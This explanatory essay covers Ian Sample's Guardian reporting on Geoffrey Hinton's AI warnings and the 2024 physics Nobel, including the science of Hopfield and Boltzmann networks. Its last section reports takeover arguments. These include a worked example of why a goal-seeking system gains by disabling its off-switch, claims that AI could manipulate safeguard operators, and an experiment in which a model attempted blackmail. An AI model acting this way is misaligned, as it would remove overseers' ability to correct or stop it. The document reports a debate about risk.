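# Ian Sample's reporting on Geoffrey Hinton's AI warnings and the 2024 Nobel prize in physics

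## Ian Sample, the Guardian and Hinton's departure from Google in 2023

Ian Sample is the science editor of the Guardian, a British newspaper. On 8 October 2024 he reported that John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Nobel prize in physics for their work on artificial neural networks, which underlie modern AI. His report also covered Hinton's warnings that people could lose control of AI. Those warnings had become widely known in May 2023, when Hinton, then 75, left Google.

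Sample came to the subject as a general science reporter. According to *Ian Sample*, his author page on the Canadian news site National Observer, he has a PhD in biomedical materials from Queen Mary, University of London. He edited journals at the Institute of Physics and reported for New Scientist before joining the Guardian in 2003. The articles on that page cover plastic particles in diseased arteries, moths circling lamps and a heat record in nuclear fusion. He had also written about the Nobel prizes. *Ian Sample*, the Italian magazine Internazionale's page of his translated work, includes a 2019 article with his colleague Hannah Devlin on who wins them and on the complaint that they favour men and the West. He hosts the Guardian's Science Weekly podcast with Madeleine Finlay.

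Hinton is a British-Canadian cognitive psychologist and computer scientist, and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) recounts that Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. Google hired him in 2013, when it paid $44 million for DNNresearch, a company he had founded with two of his students. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Journalists often call the three "godfathers" of AI.

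### Neural networks, weights and backpropagation

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns from data by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Its design was inspired by the brain. Complexity Digest's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) likens the units to neurons and the connections to synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another.

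Each unit holds a number, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit calculates its value by multiplying each incoming value by its connection's weight, adding the results and passing the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. In a network that sorts photographs, the brightness of each pixel goes in at one end, and scores for "cat" or "dog" come out at the other. The weights store what the network has learned, and programmers don't set them by hand.

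One old way to set the weights is to strengthen the connection between any two units that have high values at the same time. Modern networks rely on backpropagation, which passes the network's errors backwards to work out how each weight should change. Hinton explained it to the writer Martin Ford by contrasting it with evolution. An evolutionary method alters a weight slightly, runs the network again and keeps the change if the answers improve. Measuring which way each weight should move in a network with a million weights takes roughly a million such trials. Backpropagation calculates the directions instead. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and uses the chain rule to trace the error back through the layers. If *E* is the error and *w* is any one weight, a single backward sweep gives ∂*E*/∂*w*, the rate at which the error changes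 with that weight, for every weight in the network. The program then replaces each *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size, and moves on to the next examples.

Hinton did not invent the method alone, and he told Ford that many people had come up with versions of it. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) credits him as one of the researchers who introduced it and as the first to use it to learn word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words.

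### The departure

The New York Times published its interview with Hinton on Monday 1 May 2023. Prakash, summarising it for Fortune the same day, reported that Hinton now regretted his life's work because of how "bad actors" could use it, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. His most immediate fear was a flood of fake text and images that would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. He also expected AI to take away "the drudge work" and perhaps many other jobs.

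Hinton denied within hours that he had resigned in protest against Google, as some readers had assumed. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his statement on Twitter that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that appear in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*, that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He also wanted to say some good things about Google, and said people would find them more credible once he no longer worked there.

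Hinton's age was also a factor. "I'm 75, so it's time to retire," he said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He was past the usual retirement age and had held his post for ten years, so it would be an exaggeration to say he stormed out. He chose when and how to leave so that people would listen to him.

Hinton was less clear about what he wanted the industry to do. In the New York Times interview he said that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Yet he had not signed the open letter of March 2023 in which Bengio, Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. He told the BBC that AI would bring more benefits than risks in the shorter term, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", and that if the United States stopped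 alone, China would gain a lead. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports similar remarks from the EmTech Digital conference two days after the interview. Hinton said there that stopping might be rational, but that competition between companies and countries made it a naive hope. He had no "nice, simple solution" to offer. These remarks are consistent if the first describes what developers ought to do and the others predict what they will do, but Hinton did not make that distinction himself, and the newspapers mostly printed whichever half suited the story.

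### Why he changed his mind

By the spring of 2023, worries about misinformation and lost jobs were familiar, but Hinton's change of mind was new. For most of his career he had believed that computer models were weaker than the brain and that making them more like the brain would improve them. He told MIT Technology Review, in a remark that Fortune (2023) quoted, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He also told CBS in March that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less.

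Hinton started from a puzzle about size. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its neurons, according to TIME's profile of him, and he estimated that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, had far fewer. Yet at EmTech he said these models knew about a thousand times as much as a person. He thought they could hold so much more because they had a better learning procedure than the brain and a way of taking in far more experience.

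His explanation relies on the ability of identical copies of a model to share what they learn. A digital model is a list of weights, and any suitable computer can run it. Suppose a company runs *N* copies of one model on *N* machines and gives each copy different data. Copy number *k* calculates the change Δ*w*ₖ to each weight that would incorporate its new data. The copies exchange these changes, and each applies the average, (Δ*w*₁ + … + Δ*w*ₙ)/*N*. The copies are then identical again, so the company can repeat the step as often as it likes, and each copy ends up with roughly what a single model would have learned from all the data. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a clip from a later interview, Hinton calls the procedure "very democratic" and estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time.

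People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a connection in one brain is of no use in another. A physicist who wants to teach a friend quantum mechanics has to put the knowledge into sentences, each carrying about a hundred bits when spoken, and the friend has to rebuild it from them. At EmTech, Hinton called this "a long, painful process".

Hinton made the argument most carefully in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, whose abstract appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). He compared digital and analog hardware for machines that learn. Digital hardware needs a lot of energy and very precise manufacture, but the same program runs identically on every machine. Analog hardware could use much less power by exploiting the quirks of each device, as brains do. The knowledge then works only on that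 device and is lost when the device dies, so Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. An old analog machine can pass on its knowledge only if a younger one learns to mimic its outputs, which is also how he explains human education. He added that digital hardware has a second advantage, because backpropagation works far better at large scale than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. He concluded from these two points that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology.

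Engineers routinely use this mechanism to train large models, but some of Hinton's phrasing went beyond it. He told the BBC that the copies share what they know "instantly", as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. That describes copies in training, but the chatbots of 2023 did not pick up new facts from one another while they talked to customers. His numbers are also loose. At EmTech he spoke of a thousand times as much knowledge as a person has, while *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) gives "thousands of times". In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he described sharing as millions of times more efficient. There is no agreed unit for how much a person knows, and these figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

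A larger gap in the argument, which Hinton conceded at the time, is that knowing more does not make a system more intelligent. He told the BBC that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, beat any person on general knowledge "by a long way" but reasoned less well. One might also object that people learn from a handful of examples while a network needs millions, and that chatbots make things up. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports his reply to the first objection, that people lose their advantage in learning speed when compared with a large language model. He answered the second by saying that confabulation is "a signature of human memory", which makes the models more like people. Neither reply shows how well a machine will reason. The copying argument explains why digital systems can take in so much, but the rest of Hinton's alarm depended on his expectation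 that their reasoning would catch up, after which, he feared, they might take control.

### The extinction statement and its critics

In March 2023 CBS asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes his answer: "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton is the first signatory listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Bengio signed too, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta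 did not sign.

The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. That brevity helped to gather signatures, but it also means that a signature shows only concern about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future).

LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, responded in a tweet, quoted in the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, that the most common reaction among AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause such disasters and that talk of them distracted from nearer harms. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI worried more about biased automated decisions that nobody can contest,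 and about wealth moving from the public to a few private companies. In the week Hinton resigned, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had said that the harms AI already causes fall unevenly, and that people discussing its risks should ask whose needs come first.

Hinton also said that the systems of May 2023 were not yet more intelligent than people. But he and Narayanan disagreed about how much one can infer about later systems from the weakness of existing ones, and Hinton's argument about copies was a reason to expect that weakness to pass quickly. The charge of distraction applies less to Hinton than to others, since he had put fake content and lost jobs near the front of his own list. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics that work on today's problems can also help with tomorrow's.

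### What the Guardian published

Writers other than Sample covered the resignation for the Guardian. Josh Taylor and Alex Hern wrote its news report, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google* (2023), which dealt with chatbots, digital superintelligence (AI that exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work) and exploitation by bad actors. In *Careful what you wish for* (2023), a commentary in the Guardian Weekly of 12 May, John Naughton wrote that Hinton "lobbed a grenade" into the world of AI research. No report by Sample on the departure has turned up from May 2023, though one may exist.

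Sample gave his own summary seventeen months later, in his report on the Nobel prize, writing that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the harms of AI, from misinformation and lost jobs to threats to human existence. This fairly reflects what Hinton said in May 2023. It gives the motive Hinton had stated on Twitter, does not suggest a quarrel with Google, and mentions the everyday harms as well as the extreme one.

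Sample also covered the benefits AI could bring. On 2 November 2023, while the British government was hosting the first global AI safety summit, Science Weekly released an 18-minute episode about what AI could do for research. The Guardian's *Nuclear fusion, new drugs, better batteries* (2023) says that Sample joined Finlay, who presented the episode, "to look on the bright side". Mihaela van der Schaar, an expert in machine learning for medicine, told Finlay how she expected AI to change patient care. Hinton also speaks of AI's huge potential benefits in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, including treatments for disease and help against climate change.

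## The 2024 physics prize and the science Sample had to explain

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the physics prize to Hopfield, of Princeton University, and Hinton. The academy's *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) gives the citation as "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The two men shared 11 million Swedish kronor (about $1 million) equally.

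Science News' *The discovery of tools key to machine learning* (2024) reported that the choice surprised many people, since neural networks usually count as computer science. Hinton, whose first degree was in experimental psychology, said he was "flabbergasted". Hopfield, then 91, had trained as a physicist. He studied how light passes through crystals, then haemoglobin and how cells copy DNA so accurately, before he turned to the brain.

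In his report that day, Sample compared how Hopfield's network recalls a pattern to identifying a song heard briefly in a noisy bar. The next day he contributed to a Science Weekly episode on that year's Nobels. The Guardian's *All the news and science from the 2024 Nobel prizes* (2024) lists him with Nicola Davis and Hannah Devlin as the reporters who explained the awards to Madeleine Finlay, but does not specify who covered the physics prize.

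### The Hopfield network

A Hopfield network stores patterns and recovers a whole one from a damaged or partial copy. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should produce the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and ideally even from the misspelling "Vannier". Hopfield wanted a memory that could retrieve an item from part of its content, unlike ordinary computer memory, which needs the item's location.

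Hopfield borrowed the idea from magnets. Each atom in a magnetic material acts as a tiny magnet that can point up or down, and each influences the others. Large regions line up without anything directing them. He asked whether memory could arise in the same way from many simple neurons acting on one another.

Suppose the network has *N* units, and unit *i* has a value *s*ᵢ of either +1 or −1. Every pair of units has a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions. The energy of the network is

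*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all *i* and *j*, and the ½ is there because it counts each pair twice. A positive weight lowers the energy when two units agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. Hopfield's paper mostly used 0 and 1 for the two values. The ±1 version, which Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, also uses, makes the arithmetic easier, and Hopfield noted that it doubles the amount the network can store at a given accuracy.

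To store a pattern, the program takes each pair of units and adds the product of their values in that pattern to the weight between them. If the patterns are *ξ*¹, *ξ*² and so on, then *w*ᵢⱼ = Σ *ξ*ᵢ *ξ*ⱼ, summed over the patterns, and no unit has a connection to itself. This is a form of the old rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. Each weight depends only on the two units it joins, but the memory is spread across the whole network.

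To recall a pattern, the program picks a unit at random and calculates *h*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ, the weighted total of that unit's inputs. It sets the unit to +1 if the total is positive and to −1 if it is negative. It then repeats this with other units until no unit would change.

Take four units and the single pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight between units 1 and 3 is 1 × 1 = 1, and so is the weight between units 2 and 4, since (−1) × (−1) = 1. The other four pairs have a weight of −1. When the units hold the stored pattern, *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ is 1 for all six pairs, so

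*E* = −½ × 12 = −6.

Now flip the first unit, which gives (−1, −1, 1, −1). The three pairs that include unit 1 contribute −1 each and the other three still contribute 1 each, so they cancel and *E* = 0. If the program updates unit 1, the total is

*h*₁ = (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3.

This is positive, so unit 1 goes back to +1 and the energy returns to −6. If the program had picked another unit first, that unit would have kept its value, so the repair works in any order.

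The network may not recover a more heavily damaged pattern. Flipping the first two units raises the energy to +2 and leaves the state equally far from the stored pattern and its mirror image, (−1, 1, −1, 1). The mirror image also has an energy of −6, because reversing every unit leaves all the products unchanged. The network can reach either one, depending on which unit the program updates first.

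The update rule never raises the energy *E*. A change of Δ*s*ᵢ in one unit changes *E* by −Δ*s*ᵢ *h*ᵢ, and the rule only moves a unit in the direction of *h*ᵢ's sign, so *E* falls with every flip. A finite network has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop changing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) compares this to a ball rolling into the nearest valley of a landscape. The argument holds only if the weights are the same in both directions, which is not true of real brains. Bialek describes that assumption as a step backward that let Hopfield make progress. Hopfield also ran 30-unit networks with random weights that broke the symmetry. Most still settled, though some cycled between two states or wandered within a small region.

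A network can hold several patterns at once, but they interfere with one another. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five random patterns were nearly always stable. With 15, about half changed by fewer than five units, and the rest drifted into quite different states. He put the practical limit at about 0.15*N* patterns for a network of *N* units, and found that adding more eventually makes all of them irretrievable. (His paper reports that only some of the 100-unit runs were too slow to pursue, though the Academy's popular account says 100 units were too much for his computer.) Physicists later showed that in very large networks this failure is a phase transition, like a magnet losing its magnetism when heated.

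Sample's noisy bar comparison fits this well. A few seconds of music under other people's chatter is both incomplete and corrupted, and the network handles both faults with the same rule. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) similarly compares the process to recalling a song from one random line. Sample's comparison is inexact, though, because a song unfolds in time, while the basic network works with fixed patterns of equal length. A listener can also say that a song is unfamiliar, whereas about 10% of Hopfield's random starts, in networks of 30 units with five stored patterns, ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. A news report can fairly omit these differences, but the comparison explains only Hopfield's half of the prize.

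### The Boltzmann machine

A Hopfield network returns what has been stored in it. Hinton wanted a network that could find regularities in examples and produce new examples of the same kind. Between 1983 and 1985 he developed the Boltzmann machine with Terrence Sejnowski, a former doctoral student of Hopfield's, and other colleagues. They changed Hopfield's design by letting the units behave randomly and adding hidden units.

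The randomness follows a formula from nineteenth-century physics. Ludwig Boltzmann had worked out how likely a collection of particles, such as the molecules in a gas, is to be in a state of a given energy. In the network, the probability of a state **s** is proportional to

*e*^(−*E*(**s**)/*T*)

where *T* is a "temperature", a number that sets how random the units are and has nothing to do with heat. In the four-unit example, the stored pattern has an energy of −6 and the damaged one 0, so at *T* = 2 the stored pattern is *e*³, or about 20, times as likely. At *T* = 6 it is only 2.7 times as likely.

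To produce these probabilities, the program switches a unit on with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ*E*/*T*)), where Δ*E* is the amount by which switching it on lowers the energy. For the damaged first unit Δ*E* is 6, so at *T* = 2 an update repairs it about 95% of the time. This randomness is useful because a network that sometimes moves to a higher energy can escape from a shallow valley where a Hopfield network would be stuck. After enough updates the machine reaches thermal equilibrium. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) calls this "a difficult concept" because the units never stop changing, even though the share of time the network spends in each state settles down.

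The visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of an image. The hidden units don't correspond to anything in the data, but the network learns to use them to represent patterns in it. For example, suppose three visible units, now using 0 and 1, always show 000, 011, 101 or 110. The third unit is on exactly when one of the first two is on, but not both. Any two of the units look unrelated on their own, because all four pairs of values occur equally often. A machine with weights only between visible units learns from pairs, so it would produce all eight combinations equally often. A hidden unit connected to all three can capture the rule.

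Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the program fixes the visible units to a training example, lets the hidden units reach equilibrium and measures how often each pair of units is on together. In the second, it lets all the units run freely and measures the same thing. Hinton calls the phases wake and sleep, and describes the free-running network as dreaming. The program then changes each weight by

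Δ*w*ᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨*s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ⟩_data − ⟨*s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ⟩_model

where the angle brackets mean an average. If two units are on together more often with real data than when the network runs freely, the weight between them goes up. Lecture slides from I3N, a Portuguese research institute, point out that the first term is Hopfield's storage rule again, while the second removes spurious valleys. When the two averages match for every pair, learning stops.

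The rule comes from differentiating the log probability of a training example **v** with respect to *w*ᵢⱼ. That probability is the sum of *e*^(−*E*/*T*) over all settings of the hidden units, divided by the same sum over every state of the network. The derivative is the data average, which comes from the first sum, minus the model average, which comes from the second, all multiplied by 1/*T*. Each step therefore moves the weights in the direction that makes the training data more probable.

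Hinton was especially pleased that learning adjusts each weight using only information from the two units it connects. In an abstract for the American Physical Society, he called this a proof of principle that networks with hidden units could learn from local information, which most researchers had doubted. By contrast, he considers the backward pass of backpropagation implausible in a brain.

Unfortunately the Boltzmann machine was too slow to be useful. Every change to the weights required two long simulations, one for each phase.

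### What trains today's models

In its press release, the Academy called the laureates' methods "the foundation of today's powerful machine learning" but did not mention backpropagation, the main method developers use to train today's large models. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train layers of hidden units to do tasks that are impossible without such units. Chatbots are not large Boltzmann machines, though a reader of the press release could easily conclude that they are.

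Boltzmann machines helped revive the field. In the 1990s researchers struggled to train networks with many layers because the error signal became tiny as it passed back through them. Hinton returned to the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has connections only between visible and hidden units, so all the hidden units can update at once. In 2002 he published a shortcut for training it, called contrastive divergence. The program starts from a training example, updates the hidden units, uses them to reconstruct the visible ones and updates the hidden units again. It then compares the correlations in the example with those in the reconstruction, without waiting for the sleep phase to reach equilibrium.

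In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues stacked these machines. Each one learned from the hidden units of the one below, and the resulting weights gave backpropagation a good starting point. Within a few years researchers had found other ways to set the starting weights, and faster processors made the stacks unnecessary. In his Nobel lecture Hinton compared the stacks to an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction and is not needed afterwards. Graham Taylor, a former student of his, told Physics Today that the excitement over this work had drawn new students into the field, and that without it deep learning "wouldn't have happened the same way", which seems fair but can't be tested.

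*Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* notes renewed interest in Hopfield networks because they are closely related to transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. The two have similar mathematics but are trained differently.

### Whether it is physics

Sample quoted two British computer scientists who disagreed about the award. Wendy Hall called it "a bit of a stretch", while Michael Wooldridge welcomed it.

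The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) gives the Nobel committee's reasons. It first argues that the equations came from physics. The total *h*ᵢ has the same form as the field that aligns the atoms in a magnet, and *E* has the form of a magnet's energy. Physicists also used what they already knew about spin glasses, disordered magnets with many competing low-energy states, to calculate how much a Hopfield network can store. Using the methods of physics to answer a question about memory is much better evidence for the committee's view than shared equations, which are common across many fields.

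The committee's other argument was that neural networks have become indispensable to physicists. They helped researchers find the Higgs boson, map neutrinos from the Milky Way and make an image of a black hole. In Science News, Max Welling, an AI researcher in Amsterdam, challenged doubters to name a technology with a bigger impact on physics. These uses show that the work benefits physics, but by the same reasoning the inventors of the electronic computer should have won the prize decades ago.

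Hopfield defines physics by its method. He called his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view* (Hopfield, 2024). *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024) quotes an older essay in which he says that physics, for him, "was not subject matter" but the conviction that one can take things apart and understand quantitatively how the parts work together. In *John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson on the 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024), the two former members of the physics committee connect the award to Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More is Different", which argues that large systems have properties that cannot simply be inferred from their parts.

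Hopfield's network clearly qualifies under this definition. The New World column *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?* (2024) rejected the objection for Hopfield but said "Hinton is another matter", while granting that the Boltzmann machine had clear links to theoretical physics. The doubt is reasonable because, although the Boltzmann machine puts statistical physics to a new use, backpropagation is calculus and owes little to the physics of magnets or gases. Hall's phrase fits the prize best where the citation moves from these two networks to machine learning in general.

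### Who else deserved credit

Other critics accepted the subject but objected to the winners. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long disputed the standard history of neural networks, called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a reply to *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford, 2025), a mailing-list notice for a discussion of the prize. His main example is Shun'ichi Amari, who in 1972 published a network that stored patterns as correlations in its weights and recalled them from similar patterns. In *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI, yet they're being written out*, the historian Hansun Hsiung (2024) agrees that Amari came first and describes his learning algorithm as mathematically equivalent to Hopfield's. Hsiung also reports frustration in Japan, where an Asahi Shimbun editorial said that Japanese researchers should also have won.

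The committee gave Amari very little space. Its scientific background cites his 1972 paper, along with work by Kaoru Nakano and William Little, in a group of six references attached to one sentence about models inspired by magnets, but the sentence names none of them. The document does name Kunihiko Fukushima, who built an ancestor of today's image-recognition networks. It also says that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" backpropagation, and cites earlier work by Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos without naming them in the text. The reference list omits Alexey Ivakhnenko, who was training networks with several layers in Ukraine in the 1960s. The press release and the popular account, which far more people read, mention none of these predecessors.

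Hopfield's paper cites the earlier work from which he took the storage rule and explains how his model differed from Little's. The paper's partial reference list on PubMed Central includes articles by Amari from 1977 and 1978. Schmidhuber says that Hopfield cited these but left out the crucial one from 1972, both in that paper and in a survey 25 years later. If so, Hopfield failed to give credit, but this does not show that he copied. Hsiung writes that the American and Japanese groups reached their results independently.

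Stephen Grossberg, another pioneer of neural networks, made a similar complaint on a neuroscience mailing list. *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (Grossberg, 2024) includes a reply from the physicist Sara Solla, who said Grossberg was comparing his work with Hopfield's 1984 paper and ignoring the one from 1982. Schmidhuber's case for Grossberg rests largely on the 1984 paper, in which Hopfield replaced the two-valued units with continuous ones. But Schmidhuber also cites work by Grossberg from 1978, so the dates do not settle the matter entirely in Hopfield's favour.

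A commentary in Fortune (2024) said the prize overlooked Werbos and Amari, citing backpropagation as one reason. According to the press release, Hinton was honoured for the Boltzmann machine instead. But if the committee wanted to reward work that "enables machine learning", there was a stronger case for backpropagation and the people who worked on it before 1986.

Schmidhuber concedes that Hopfield added the energy argument for units that update one at a time and an analysis of how much the network can store, though he considers both mostly irrelevant to modern AI. These additions also make the work physics, and they drew many physicists into the field in the 1980s. The committee could more easily defend honoring Hopfield as a physicist than as the first inventor of the network named after him.

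## Hinton's warning about losing control, from the prize announcement to late 2026

Hinton joined the Nobel press conference by phone from a hotel in California and repeated his warning. Sample reported that Hinton expected AI's influence to be comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, except that machines would exceed people in intellectual ability instead of physical strength. Hinton looked forward to better healthcare and big gains in productivity, but he also worried that AI systems might become more intelligent than people and "eventually take control".

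Other newsrooms worked from the same call. In *Nobel prize in physics goes to machine learning pioneers* (2024), Reuters left the danger out of the headline but quoted Hinton on it in the article, along with his hopes for healthcare and his remark that "in the same circumstances I would do the same again". The headline of Griffin's (2024) article for the Independent, *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to ‘godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*, continued "who warned it could wipe out humanity", but none of the remarks he quoted from that day goes so far. Griffin also left out the benefits and placed Hinton at a ceremony in Sweden, but he noted that the prize citation did not mention the warnings.

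Sample's selection is closer to Reuters', but he also included the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which the other two left out. That comparison is the most useful of the remarks because it explains the rest. If machines do intellectual work better than people, that ability will make them both very valuable and hard to control.

Sample quoted Hall and Wooldridge on the award but did not quote anyone who disputed Hinton's warning. Neither did Reuters or Griffin, and few readers expect a same-day report on a prize to include a debate about extinction. But a critic would have been easy to find. Within days, LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S."

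### How machines might take control

Hinton usually makes his case piece by piece in interviews. His overall argument is that AI will become more intelligent than people, and that a system that pursues goals will find that control helps it reach them. He also argues that people have no experience of controlling anything more intelligent than themselves, and that competition discourages developers from taking the time to learn how. People could then lose control of AI systems, meaning they could no longer correct, restrain or switch them off.

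He is confident that AI will surpass people partly because identical copies pool what they learn, and partly because recent progress has been so fast. In September 2026 he told Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight that he had once thought a catastrophe possible in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. In November he told Margaret Hoover of the American programme Firing Line that people inside the big companies fear superintelligence will arrive within a few years, according to the translation in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He added that AI has begun to make itself more intelligent, which until now researchers had done.

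LeCun agrees that machines will one day exceed people but doubts that language models will get there. He argues that these models learn mostly from text, which leaves out what a child or an animal learns by moving around in the world, and that they are poor at planning. In May 2024 he wrote that before anyone worries about controlling systems much smarter than people, somebody needs at least the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. Hinton answers that a model can't predict the next word of an argument well without understanding the argument, so training on text does produce understanding. The progress of the models since then favours Hinton. His argument also doesn't depend on a machine beating people at everything, only at planning, programming and persuasion.

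The claim about goals applies even to a machine that neither hates people nor wants power. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an example Hinton gave the Atlantic in September 2026, in which someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Greater intelligence therefore removes this danger, but Hinton sees another. A system given a goal works out subgoals, the steps that lead to it, and staying in operation and stopping others from interfering help with almost any goal. He expects that a much more intelligent AI will often take control, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

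Simple arithmetic shows why this subgoal is so general. Suppose a system will finish its task with probability *p* if nobody interferes, and its operators will switch it off first with probability *s*. Its chance of success is (1 − *s*)*p*, which rises to *p* if it disables the switch, a gain of *sp*. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.1, the gain is 0.09, whether the task is curing a disease or sorting invoices. A system designed only to maximize its chance of success will disable the switch if it can do so without penalty. To prevent this, the designers must give interference with people a penalty greater than *sp*, and must get this right even in situations they did not foresee.

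In a 2019 article for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolution gave to social animals but engineers have no reason to build into machines. This is a good reply to science fiction, but the arithmetic above involves no such drive. LeCun's stronger answer is to build AI that can act only to fulfil the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails, which amounts to making the penalty for interference high enough. Hinton accepts that a more intelligent system might be safer if it cared mainly about human well-being, but he told the Atlantic that the main concern of present systems "is to achieve whatever goal you give them". The two men disagree less about the logic than about whether engineers can make the guardrails work.

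Hinton also points to AI that tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened its task. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's researchers invented a company and designed the situation to leave the model few other options. The experiment is evidence that models can think of blackmail and attempt it, but it does not measure how often they would do so in ordinary use.

Hinton relies on comparisons when he discusses the lack of experience with things smarter than people. He likened people beside a future AI to three-year-old children in Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). In an April 2025 CBS interview, reported by TechSpot, he compared them to the owner of a cute tiger cub who can't be sure what it will want when it grows up. On the Big Technology podcast, he challenged listeners to name a case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more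 intelligent one. The newsletter *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* put that challenge at the top of its summary.

LeCun answers that the most intelligent people are seldom in charge. Presidents and company directors give orders to experts who know far more than they do. Hinton replies that the differences in intelligence between people are small, and that the only example he can find of control across a large gap is a baby controlling its mother. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made a better objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, because it does not depend on finding a precedent. They argue that what matters is how much power a system has, which its owners can limit with restricted access, audits and fail-safes, much as a bank protects itself against clever employees.

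Hinton's reply is that AI could manipulate the people who operate these safeguards. A profile in Fortune (2024) quotes his remark to 60 Minutes that AI systems "will be able to manipulate people", having learned from every novel and from "all the books by Machiavelli". A system that can persuade its operators to disable a safeguard does not need to defeat it by technical means. This is a weakness in any safeguard that relies on human judgement, but it does not mean that persuasion would work every time, on every operator, without anyone noticing.

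Hinton's view of competition has changed least since 2023. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026) reports his complaint that the companies think about short-term profits and not about where the technology is heading. Some evidence now points the other way. Ma reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and SpaceX had backed a call from their rival Anthropic to slow the development of the most advanced models, which Hinton considered better than nothing but not good enough. He is more hopeful about governments. He told Derbyshire that they will eventually cooperate because all countries share an interest in not letting AI replace people, but he questioned whether they will do it in time. This suggests that competition delays caution but doesn't rule it out, a weaker claim than the one he made in 2023 but easier to defend.

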